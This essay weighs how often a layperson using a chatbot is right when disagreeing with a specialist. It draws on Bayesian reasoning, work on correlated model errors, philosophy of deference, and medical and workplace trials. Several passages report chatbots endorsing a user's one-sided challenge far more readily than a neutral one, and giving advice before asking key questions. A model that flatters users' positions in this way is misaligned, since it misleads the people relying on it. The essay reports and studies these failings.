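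Suppose a model endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Its endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 4, so a claim that started at 50% rises to 80%. Ten independent sources of that quality would raise the odds from even to more than a million to one. But a colleague who only repeats the model's answer would do so whether it was true or false. That colleague's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, so ten such colleagues leave the claim at 80%. Goldman's example was a guru with slavish followers. He added that followers who copy the guru only some of the time also contribute nothing if they are as likely to copy a false belief as a true one.

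Colleagues who each type their own question are slightly more independent than colleagues who all rely on the same reply, because their prompts differ and a model's replies vary. But any consistent error in the model affects them all. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates and found that repeated answers from one model share an error on each question, which averaging cannot remove. A colleague who reads the tax rule after reading the chatbot's answer adds evidence, because that colleague might have caught a mistake.

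Asking several different models helps less than one might hope. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. The models were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. For *n* judges with an average error correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

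*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

The three models have a correlation of 0.56, so they count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges. The team also made ten judges from five smaller models, each with two styles of prompt. These had a lower correlation of 0.21 and counted as about 3.5 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues point out that these numbers measure how much independent information the judges provide and do not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

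On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors.

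Because specialists train on the same textbooks and follow the same guidance, they also share errors, though perhaps fewer than models do. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found that when models and human experts appraised cancer research papers, the models agreed with one another more than the experts did. This was partly because the models gave longer answers, which had more room to overlap. A second accountant's opinion is therefore probably worth more than a second chatbot's, provided the accountant did not consult the same chatbot.

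### Whether outsiders should form their own view

Goldman's novice only chooses between experts, but many challengers form their own opinion about the tax rule or the diagnosis. Nathan Ballantyne describes one version of this in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019). In his account, an expert needs enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to weigh it. An *epistemic trespasser* is competent in one field but passes judgment in another without meeting both conditions. For example, Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace, later promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer.

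The article covers experts who make judgments outside their field, not people with no special expertise, so it applies better to a finance chief who second-guesses the marketing chief than to a patient who second-guesses a doctor. In *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf*, Ballantyne and Dunning (2018) also count untrained novices as trespassers. A chatbot can give either kind of trespasser much of the evidence they lack, but little of the skill needed to weigh it.

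Ballantyne considers three defences a trespasser might offer: that the other field has nothing relevant to add, that the trespasser's own evidence settles the matter, and that the trespasser's skills carry over. He thinks these defences seldom succeed. Against the third, he cites research showing that skills transfer poorly between settings. In one study, experimenters told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. About three quarters gave a number. One boy answered 36 and said the problem was easy because he only had to add. A manager who reads commercial contracts well could make the same kind of mistake by reading a tax rule for its business sense when the answer depends on a definition.

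Ballantyne objects to confident opinions from outsiders but not to their investigating. He also suggests a "right of way", by which trespassers can test their answer on someone from the field. At work, this could mean showing the chatbot's answer to the accountant and asking what is wrong with it before taking it to the board. Levy and Varley are more lenient in *Mind the guardrails*, arguing that trespassers often have the relevant skills and evidence but must also know how and to whom to defer.

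Some philosophers think laypeople should leave their own judgment out altogether. Worsnip's survey of the debate, *Deference to Experts*, attributes this "strong view" to Michael Huemer, Linda Zagzebski and Thomas Grundmann. *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023) quotes and criticises Grundmann's version, that "the use of our own reasoning concerning *p* is to be bracketed", where *p* is whatever the expert believes. The practical argument for this view is that people overrate themselves. An ideal thinker would give their own view a tiny weight beside the expert's, but real people give it too much, so they would make fewer mistakes by giving it none.

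Jennifer Lackey replies that the rule fails when an expert's claim is obviously absurd. If an accountant reports record revenue for a company that has sold nothing, the chief executive should not set aside their own judgment. Worsnip thinks this reply is stronger against a single expert than against a broad consensus, and an office dispute usually involves only one expert. He also describes a dilemma about who counts as an expert. People with recognised status are easy to find but sometimes unreliable, while people with a reliable record deserve deference but a layperson will struggle to identify them.

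Deferring to specialists on facts also does not settle questions of value. As Worsnip notes, an economist may know which policies raise GDP without having special authority on whether GDP is the right goal. An accountant can say how likely the tax office is to reject a deduction, but the directors should decide how much risk the company takes. An accountant who presents a preference for caution as a rule is also going beyond their expertise. The Noahpinion blog post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. If Abbott was right that occupations compete for jurisdiction, specialists have helped to draw those boundaries themselves.

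Worsnip also reports an argument, going back to John Stuart Mill, that groups find the truth more often when some members challenge accepted opinion. If nobody in an office ever questions the accountant, the accountant's mistakes will remain. This is a good reason to allow challenges, but it does not make any particular challenge likely to be right.

Deferring to the specialist seems a sensible default on factual questions within their training. How strongly to defer depends on how accurate each side is.

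### How often each side is right when they disagree

Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether an expense is deductible. Let *s* be the specialist's chance of being right and *c* the challenger's, where the challenger is the person using the chatbot, not the model alone. Assume for now that their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is right. The specialist alone is right with probability *s*(1 − *c*), and the challenger alone with probability *c*(1 − *s*). Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that the specialist is right in a disagreement:

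*s*(1 − *c*) / *c*(1 − *s*) = [*s* / (1 − *s*)] ÷ [*c* / (1 − *c*)].

Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so the formula is the specialist's odds divided by the challenger's. A specialist who is right 85% of the time has odds of 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.7, and a challenger who is right 60% of the time has odds of 1.5. The specialist is then favoured by about 3.8 to 1, a 79% chance of being right. The table gives the result for three challengers. The accuracies here and below are illustrative, but medical experiments have measured real ones for laypeople.

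| Challenger's overall accuracy | How often the two disagree | Specialist right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 43% | 79% |
| 80% | 29% | 59% |
| 90% | 22% | 39% |

The middle row may be the most surprising. When a specialist who is right 85% of the time disagrees with a challenger who is right 80% of the time, the specialist is right in only 59% of cases. Most of the specialist's correct answers are to questions that the challenger also gets right, so they never lead to a dispute.

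### What breaks the formula

The two sides may make the same mistakes, for instance because the accountant and the chatbot both rely on outdated guidance. In the earlier example of the 80% challenger, if errors are independent, both sides are wrong on 3 of 100 questions, the specialist alone is right on 17 and the challenger alone is right on 12. The specialist is therefore right in 59% of disagreements. If both sides are wrong on 10 questions instead, and each side's overall accuracy stays the same, the specialist alone is right on 10 and the challenger alone on 5, so the specialist is right in 67% of disagreements.

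The gap is 5 questions in both cases, because on yes-or-no questions it always equals the difference in overall accuracy. Shared errors reduce the number of disagreements but not the gap, so the side that is more accurate overall is right in a larger share of them. Shared errors also make agreement less reassuring. When the two sides agree, they are right 96% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 88% of the time in the example with 10 shared errors.

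A bigger problem is that people do not challenge every answer they disagree with. The challenger who is right 60% of the time disagrees with the specialist on 43 questions in 100, and is right on 9 of them. Suppose this challenger objects only when they know something specific about the case, and so raises 8 of the 9 right objections but only 8 of the 34 wrong ones. Each side is then right in half of the disputes, although the specialist is far more accurate overall.

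Selection can also work against a challenger. The 90% challenger is right in 61% of all disagreements. But if they object mostly when the specialist's answer is unwelcome, wishful thinking may lead them to raise 80% of their wrong objections and only 40% of their right ones. The specialist would then be right in 56% of the disputes raised. In general, the specialist's odds of being right in the disputes raised are their odds across all disagreements, multiplied by the share of wrong objections that the challenger raises and divided by the share of right ones.

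Specialists also affect which disputes are escalated. An accountant who immediately sees their own mistake will probably correct it quietly, so the disputes that reach the chief executive are disproportionately those in which the accountant stood firm. Complaints from specialists and court records therefore cannot show how often challengers are right across all their disagreements.

Many workplace questions have more than two possible answers, such as how large a bonus should be or what a business is worth. The two sides can then disagree and both be wrong, so a manager who proves that the accountant's valuation is wrong has not shown that the chatbot's is right. If the specialist is right 60% of the time and the challenger 40%, their errors are independent, and their wrong answers never match, they disagree on 76 questions in 100. The specialist is right in 47% of those disagreements, the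 challenger in 21%, and neither in 32%.

Goldman argued that a correct answer is better evidence of skill when a question has many possible answers than when it is yes-or-no, because a guess is less likely to be right. For example, a mechanic who picks the right repair out of many possible ones is unlikely to have guessed. For the same reason, when two people independently choose the same answer out of many, their agreement is strong evidence that the answer is right. This reasoning is risky with models because they often agree on the same wrong answer, as the Colombian law test shows.

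### What a chatbot's endorsement is worth

A decider may want to ask a chatbot whether a challenge is right. How much the reply should count depends on how often the model endorses right challenges and how often it endorses wrong ones. In another illustrative example, a challenge has a 20% chance of being right before anyone asks, close to the 21% of disagreements in which the 60% challenger is right. The challenger describes the dispute from their own side, and the model endorses 90% of right challenges and 60% of wrong ones.

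Out of 100 such challenges, 20 are right, and the model endorses 18 of them. It also endorses 48 of the 80 wrong ones. Of the 66 endorsed challenges, 18 are right, so an endorsement raises the chance that a challenge is right from 20% to only 27%.

Now suppose the prompt is neutral and gives the facts and the competing answers without revealing who holds which. If the model endorses 85% of right challenges and 20% of wrong ones, it endorses 17 right challenges and 16 wrong ones, so the chance that an endorsed challenge is right rises to 52%. The model endorses slightly fewer right challenges with this prompt, but its endorsement is much stronger evidence because it endorses so few wrong ones. A 52% chance justifies looking into the matter but not overruling the accountant. If the challenge had started with a 50% chance of being right, perhaps because the challenger knew something about the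 case that the accountant did not, the same endorsement would have raised it to 81%.

Researchers can measure how much a prompt's wording affects a given model's answers. *SyPS* (2026), for example, compares a neutral prompt with one that begins "I really need you to tell me my view on this is reasonable". Few managers would type that, but "my accountant is being difficult about this" probably has some of the same effect.

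A refusal to endorse a challenge is much more informative than an endorsement. With the one-sided prompt, the model rejects only 2 right challenges and 32 wrong ones, so the chance that a rejected challenge is right falls to 6%, compared with 4% under the neutral prompt. A person who is plainly hoping for a chatbot's support should therefore take its disagreement seriously.

A chatbot's agreement is little evidence that a challenge is right if the challenger kept asking until it agreed. If a challenger uses the one-sided prompt up to three times, and the replies are independent, the model will endorse almost every right challenge at least once, but also 94% of the wrong ones. An endorsed challenge then has a 21% chance of being right, almost the same as before the chatbot was consulted. The decider sees only the final reply, and would have to ask for the whole conversation to learn about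 the earlier attempts.

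## Medical experiments on how accurate laypeople are with a search engine or a chatbot

The formula for disagreements depends on how often a layperson with a chatbot is right, which medical researchers have measured. They usually give people a *vignette*, a short written description of a patient, and ask what the illness might be and how urgently the patient needs care (*triage*). They then compare the answers with those that doctors settled on beforehand.

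### What people gained from searching the web

Before chatbots, doctors complained about patients who had consulted "Dr Google", and some governments ran campaigns telling people not to google their symptoms. Levine and Mehrotra (2021), in *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, tested whether searching helped or harmed. In April 2019 they gave each of 5,000 American adults one of 48 vignettes and asked them to imagine it described a close family member. The vignettes were under 50 words and covered common illnesses and severe ones, such as heart attacks. Participants listed three possible diagnoses and chose a level of urgency. They then searched the web, for 12 minutes on average, and answered again.

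After searching the web, the share of people with the right diagnosis among their three guesses rose from 49.8% to 54.0%. Triage did not improve. Before searching, 74.5% of people correctly judged whether the patient needed care within a day, and 74.1% did afterwards. 85% of people kept their original diagnosis. Of the others, 478 switched from a wrong diagnosis to a right one and 268 did the reverse. Average confidence was 3.8 out of 5 both before and after, although about half of the participants had the wrong diagnosis each time. The study had no comparison group that thought again without searching, so searching may not account for the whole gain.

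Before searching, people correctly diagnosed only 40% of the emergencies but recognized that 87% needed care within a day. If the same is true in offices, a manager may be right that something in the accounts needs attention but wrong about what it is.

Levine and Mehrotra also gave the vignettes to 21 primary care physicians at Harvard Medical School, who answered without the internet. The physicians got 95.7% of the diagnoses and 91.2% of the triage decisions right. If the physician's errors are independent of the layperson's, the formula implies that when only one of them has the right diagnosis, it is the physician about 95% of the time. For triage, it is the physician about 78% of the time.

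The physicians' scores probably overstate their accuracy. Levine and Mehrotra, both internists, decided which answers were correct and left out obscure illnesses, so the physicians only had to agree with two colleagues about fairly clear cases.

*A randomized controlled trial of online symptom searching* (Martin, Quaye and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial of 300 patients waiting in two Johns Hopkins emergency departments in Baltimore with new, non-urgent symptoms. The researchers, some of whom worked at Google, randomly assigned them to search Google with its health features on, to search with those features off, or not to search. Each patient then listed three likely diagnoses, and so did the clinician who saw them. At least two of the patient's diagnoses matched the clinician's for 27.0% of those who searched with the features on, 28.3% of those who searched with them off, and 23.8% of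 those who did not search. Chance could easily explain so small a difference. The typical search lasted under four minutes, and nearly half of all the patients had already looked up their symptoms before arriving, which would also have made any benefit of searching look smaller.

Martin and colleagues counted a patient as accurate if the patient agreed with the clinician. A patient who was right when the clinician was wrong would have counted as inaccurate, so the trial could not have detected a correct challenge to the clinician.

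### A trial of three chatbots with 1,298 people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative trial so far of laypeople using chatbots. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the scenarios, listed the conditions worth considering. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache during a night out at the cinema.

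The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that could use whatever they normally used at home. Most of the control group searched the web or relied on what they already knew. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, which gave 600 answers per group.

The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the full text of a scenario. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group did so in 47%, according to heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*. The groups did about equally well at deciding what to do next, with around 43% of their answers right, compared with 56.3% for the models alone and 20% for a random guess.

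| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named a relevant condition while talking to a user | Chose the right course of action when given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

On average, the models named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, 26 percentage points less often than when they had the full text. Users' final answers included a relevant condition at least 34 points less often than the conversations did. By this rough breakdown, more accuracy was lost after the models had named a relevant condition than before.

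Part of the early loss came from users' incomplete descriptions. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information, and only seven of those users mentioned further symptoms later.

The models also made mistakes. They suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were relevant. In one conversation, the model focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the problem. In another, it recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line, although the participants were in Britain.

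In *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), Bean told The New York Times that "very, very small words make very big differences" to the advice. Two people using GPT-4o described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One wrote that the headache was the worst ever and had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o sent that person to the emergency room. It advised the other to rest in a dark room.

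Finally, people often left the chatbot's correct suggestions out of their answers. They listed 1.3 conditions on average, of which 39% were relevant, compared with 34% of the chatbots' suggestions. People were therefore choosing only slightly better than they would have at random. One participant explained a choice by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident". A more careful participant held back a symptom to test the chatbot's suggestions later.

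Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. Models sometimes scored above 80% on medical licensing exam questions on topics where their users scored below 20%. When the researchers replaced the participants with LLMs playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. A vendor's test with simulated users may therefore overstate how well a workplace assistant will work with employees.

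Bean's results may understate how accurate laypeople with a chatbot would be in some office disputes. A patient has to describe how they feel, but a manager can often paste in the accountant's memo, the contract and the rule, which gives the chatbot something closer to the full scenario. The manager still has to recognise the right answer among several. This is an inference, because Bean and colleagues tested only medical questions.

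### Whether newer models would change the result

The trial ran from August to October 2024, and all three models date from that year. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that the trial had used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since dealt with some of the concerns (Riddle, 2026, *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*). One of Bean's co-authors replies in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that triage studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain.

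A stronger model should make fewer wrong suggestions. It can also ask for what the user left out, and there is good evidence that this helps. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) built five chatbots on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users with real symptoms to one of them. One chatbot let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Each of the four was significantly more accurate than the user-led one. The two that followed standard medical questions included the right diagnosis among their top five in 78% of cases, and the two that chose their own questions did so in 72%, a difference that could be due to chance.

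However, Breda and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, scored the chatbot's list rather than the user's conclusion. Their experiment therefore shows how to reduce the early loss of accuracy in Bean's trial, but not the larger loss that followed. They also treated the diagnosis that users reported getting from a healthcare provider as the correct one, so a provider's mistake would have counted against the chatbot.

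Current chatbots do not reliably interview people before giving medical advice. In July 2026, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues sent four scripted complaints to Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the OpenAI model closest to the one in ChatGPT (*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, 2026). In 9 of the 12 conversations, the first reply gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any question.

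In one script, the patient reported vomiting and blamed it on food poisoning. The patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin dose, but none of the models asked about chronic illness or regular medicines in its first reply. When the researchers added a short instruction to ask questions first, none of the 12 conversations began with home-care advice. But only one of the three models then asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicines at the start. The models did better once a patient mentioned a dangerous plan, such as going to sleep, and corrected 8 of 9 such plans without that instruction. Four scripts are too few to estimate how often any of this happens, and no real patients took part.

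A German experiment from March 2024 suggests that better descriptions alone may not be enough. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 600 laypeople whether a described patient needed an emergency room, a doctor or only self-care. The participants answered again after seeing advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada but did not improve with ChatGPT (54.8% before, 54.2% after).

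The researchers had entered the symptoms themselves, so the participants could not have left anything out. ChatGPT's advice tended to make people more cautious. The share who chose self-care when that was enough fell from 16.3% to 8.1%.

Kopka and colleagues also counted what people did when they and the tool disagreed, which is close to what a manager would want to know, but these counts conflict with the study's accuracy figures. They list 170 people in the Ada group who started with a wrong answer and then received correct advice, while the accuracy figures imply that only about 141 people in that group started with a wrong answer.

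According to *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, a review of earlier tests, average triage accuracy ranged from 58% to 70% for language models and from 47% to 62% for laypeople. Someone who copied a typical model's triage advice exactly would therefore have improved only modestly. Copying a model's diagnosis could have helped much more, but Bean's participants missed most of that improvement.

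Some training seems to help people use a model's answers. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model chose the right top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. The students presumably knew which findings mattered and could recognise a plausible answer. The cases also differed from Bean's, so the contrast between the two studies is only suggestive. It fits the idea that a finance chief questioning a tax adviser will get more from a chatbot than a marketing chief doing the same.

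A larger trial may soon give better numbers. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* is the registry entry for a trial in which 6,360 adults answered a vignette, used either DeepSeek or a search engine, and answered again. The researchers also gave the vignettes to 33 physicians, so they could directly estimate who is right when a layperson and a doctor differ. The university finished collecting data in July 2025, but the entry contains no results. The trial used DeepSeek V3 and R1, both well behind the models of December 2026. Capital Medical University's *Improving the Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* describes a planned trial of whether a three-minute lesson makes people better at using ChatGPT and Gemini. That trial had not begun recruiting by mid-2026.

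### How models compare with doctors

A patient who has read that AI outperforms doctors is probably thinking of tests in which the model works alone. In one, published in April 2026, researchers compared OpenAI's o1 with attending physicians, the senior doctors responsible for patients, on real emergency department cases. Doctors judged the answers without knowing who had written them. According to *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026), o1 did better than the physicians at every stage of diagnosis the study measured. Many later models are stronger than o1, so this is good evidence that a model can outperform senior doctors at diagnosis from a written record.

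Sivanathan and colleagues point out that o1 was not significantly better than the physicians at including the diagnoses a doctor must not miss. They also point out that even at the first stage, when little information was available, o1 was reading clinicians' notes, which a patient typing at home does not have. The clinicians had already asked the questions and decided what was worth recording.

Doctors seem to lose some of their advantage when they cannot ask questions. Breda and colleagues had physicians read conversations between patients and the chatbot and list the five most likely diagnoses. These physicians could not examine the patient or follow up on an odd answer. The chatbot's list was more accurate, and other physicians, who ranked three lists without knowing who had made each one, put the chatbot's first in over half of the 517 cases.

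*MentalHospital* (2026) tested clinicians and models in simulated psychiatric interviews, where they had to draw out the information themselves. On objective measures of clinical competence, experts scored an average of 37 percentage points higher than the best medical model, and trainees scored 27 points higher. But the best models matched or beat the experts in ratings of diagnostic rigour and choice of treatment.

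A model can also answer without enough information. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations, in which researchers cut the patient's history to a fifth of its length. The models flagged that they could not yet decide in 13.8% of these cases, compared with 5.2% when the history was complete. In a workplace dispute, a chatbot may well give an opinion without a missing contract that an accountant would probably ask for first.

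According to the headline of an August 2026 article in The Conversation, AI can now diagnose illness very well, but doctors keep an edge in choosing between treatments. Bean's results show a similar gap for the models alone, which named a relevant condition in 95% of cases but chose the right course of action in 56%. Like treatment decisions, most workplace disputes are about what to do.

Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested a more recent product on that kind of decision. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health for consumers in January 2026. The researchers wrote 60 vignettes and ran each in 16 variations, which produced 960 recommendations. Public Health Post's *When Health Advice Comes With No Waiting Room* gives the accuracy at each level of urgency:

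| Level of urgency | Correct recommendations |
|---|---|
| Non-urgent, manageable at home | 35.2% |
| Routine | 93% |
| Urgent | 76.9% |
| Emergency | 48.4% |

ChatGPT Health did well on cases of intermediate urgency and poorly on the least and most urgent ones. It recommended slower care than necessary in 52% of the emergency tests, including some with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, told NPR that ChatGPT got textbook emergencies right but had trouble when it had to judge how long a patient could wait.

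Hua and colleagues also note that in borderline cases, the odds that the recommendation would shift were about 12 times as high when the vignette mentioned family or friends who played down the symptoms. Most shifts were toward less urgent care.

OpenAI objected that the test did not represent how people actually use ChatGPT. The objection is partly fair, since real users can answer follow-up questions. The 960 recommendations also come from only 60 cases, so one emergency that the model handled badly could count against it up to 16 times. The 52% is better read as a sign of serious weakness in some emergencies than as the share of all emergencies that ChatGPT Health would miss.

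### Specialists also follow wrong answers

Specialists use AI too, and they do not always catch its mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an answer with citations from an assistant called CORA and could change their own answers. CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model, and searched guidelines, textbooks and case reports before answering.

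The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. These results imply that in 219 of the 736 decisions, only the physician or only CORA was right at first. CORA was right in 171 of these (78%) and the physician in 48.

The same counts give CORA an overall accuracy of 87.5%. If the errors had been independent, the formula would have predicted that CORA was right in 74% of these cases, instead of 78%. The actual share was higher because the two were both wrong 44 times, compared with about 27 expected by chance. As in the earlier examples, shared errors favour the side that is more accurate overall.

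The physicians would have scored higher if they had copied CORA's answer every time, which counts against always giving the specialist the last word. But the questions were complete and came from medical exams that are partly or wholly public, so the model may have seen some in training. On open-ended questions about cases published after its training, the Llama 4 version of CORA was right only 62% of the time. Those questions may also have been harder, because they offered no answers to choose from.

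Physicians gave way more often when they thought CORA's citations supported its answer. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the citations supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, so some of these wrong answers may simply have been more plausible. Still, an accountant may be more likely to give way to a manager's wrong chatbot answer if it cites a paragraph of the tax code that seems to fit.

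Sivanathan and colleagues describe a study in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics where an AI assistant gave potentially harmful recommendations in 7.8% of patient visits. Clinicians followed the harmful advice, fully or partly, in 59% of those cases, although a later review found that this had harmed no patients. A specialist who asks a chatbot before answering a challenge may therefore repeat the challenger's mistake.

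### Nobody in these trials was arguing with a doctor

Bean's participants had a scenario and a chatbot but no doctor's opinion to accept or dispute. Someone who challenges a doctor already has a diagnosis, and perhaps a letter that states the facts in medical language. Pasting that letter into a chatbot could prevent much of the early loss that Bean and colleagues found. But a person who wants the doctor to be wrong may give a one-sided account of the case or ignore a reply that supports the doctor. None of these experiments measured either effect.

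The researchers also chose the cases, whereas people who challenge a doctor choose which cases to dispute. Levine and Mehrotra found that people in poor health were about 16 percentage points more accurate at diagnosis than otherwise similar people in excellent health, so experience of illness seems to help. A patient who has lived with a rare disease for ten years may know more about it than a doctor who has never treated it. Bean and colleagues used common conditions and warn that results might differ for rare ones. The average participant's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to that of patients who feel strongly enough to object.

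In most of the trials, doctors also supplied the answers counted as correct. This is reasonable when several doctors agree on a clear case, but a layperson gets no credit for catching a mistake they all share. To find out how often patients are right when they disagree with their doctors, researchers would need an answer from another source, such as a biopsy or what happened to the patient a year later.

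A chatbot's value also depends on the alternative. Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, told NPR that chatbots' advice is "substantially better than nothing", which matters a lot to people who cannot afford a doctor. In a dispute, the alternative is a specialist who has already given an answer, so a chatbot has to meet a higher standard.

Martin's trial came closest to a real exchange because its patients then saw a clinician. Only 13 of the 300 brought up anything they had found online, and nine of those were worried about a diagnosis that was already on the clinician's list. The other four may have raised something the clinician had not considered.

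## Experiments with employees who use AI outside their own occupation

Office workers also use chatbots for work that belongs to another occupation, and a few experiments have compared the results with specialists' work. These experiments are closer to workplace disputes than the medical trials are. But none had non-specialists argue with specialists, so any conclusions about disputes are inferences.

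### How often workers ask about someone else's job

The best figures come from OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT and can see how people use it. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) analysed a random sample of more than 800,000 work-related messages from US users. Chin and Richmond took each user's occupation from the role entered for a ChatGPT Business account, and kept eight occupational groups, including finance, legal, human resources and marketing. A model matched each message to a work activity in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations.

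Chin and Richmond called a message generic if most of the eight groups do that kind of work, such as writing emails. They classed any other message as within the user's occupation if the activity belonged to that occupation or came close, and as cross-occupation if it did not. Generic messages made up 61.5% of the total, messages within the user's occupation 21.8%, and cross-occupation messages 16.8%. Cross-occupation messages were 43.5% of those that were not generic.

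Specialists also use AI outside their own occupation. Excluding generic messages, the cross-occupation share was 69% for people in human resources and 56% for people in legal jobs. An HR officer who resents a manager's use of a chatbot may well be using one for legal or financial questions. Calculating financial data was among the three most common finance tasks in all seven groups outside finance.

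The 16.8% includes requests that don't challenge a specialist. A sales manager who asks ChatGPT to work out a profit margin adds to the figure even if the accountant would have given the same answer, or if the company has no accountant. Among users with a typical volume of messages, the share was 18.9% in workspaces with two to five seats and 16.3% in those with more than 100. That fits the idea that people turn to ChatGPT when they have no specialist to ask, but the heaviest users showed no such pattern.

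Chin and Richmond also could not see how good the answers were, whether anyone used them, or whether a specialist reviewed them. O*NET describes how work has been divided among occupations in the past, and salespeople may have been calculating margins all along. The figure therefore shows that outsiders often have an AI answer to a specialist's question, but not how often they are right.

### Planning an article and writing one

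*The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that compared the quality of employees' work at IG Group, a British financial trading company. The 78 participants were given two tasks that belong to IG's web analysts, who write articles about investing for the company's website. Each person first planned an article by choosing its structure, keywords and main points, and then wrote it.

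Twelve of the participants were web analysts. Another 26 were marketing specialists, who understood what such articles are for but did not write them. The other 40 were technologists, such as software developers and data scientists. The researchers randomly chose who could use a generative AI tool made for IG. They designed the experiment in 2024, and the published accounts do not name the model behind the tool. Graders scored the work from 1 to 5, with these averages:

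| Group | Planning without AI | Planning with AI | Writing with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technologists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.42 |

With AI, the marketing specialists and technologists both planned articles about as well as the web analysts, and better than web analysts without AI. The marketing specialists also wrote articles nearly as well as the analysts, but the technologists did not.

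The technologists' writing score of 3.42 with AI comes from Rand (2026), *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*. Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) instead gives 3.38 with AI and 3.42 without. Rand's figure fits the 13% gap Rand also reports, so Harvard Business Review may have swapped the two numbers. Either way, AI barely changed the quality of the technologists' articles. Across all groups, writing took an average of 22 minutes with AI and 87 without. A company that let technologists write its articles with AI could therefore get far more of them, but the articles would be as weak as before and someone else would have to fix them.

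The researchers explain the results with *knowledge distance*, their term for how far a person's own field is from the task. A plan follows a template, and even a newcomer can tell whether a suggested heading is reasonable. Writing requires many small judgments about tone and audience, and marketing specialists knew enough to make them about the tool's drafts.

*Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) reports that technologists often made the drafts worse. They took out "marketing spin", cut articles below the best length for search engines, and deleted lines asking readers to do something next. One data scientist admitted, "I added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'"

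Harvard Business Review reports that many technologists pasted in the AI tool's text. Iavor Bojinov, one of the researchers, told Charter that people working in a field they do not understand "are just performing at the baseline of the model" and catch only blatant errors. A newer model would raise the technologists' scores directly if they mostly pasted in mediocre drafts, but it would help less if they mostly spoiled good drafts by editing them, because they would go on editing. Scoring the tool's unedited articles would help show which happened more.

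The experiment is too small to prove that marketing specialists match web analysts. Only some of the 12 analysts had the AI, so the experiment could easily have missed a real gap between the groups. The evidence that technologists fell short is stronger, because they also did worse than the larger marketing group.

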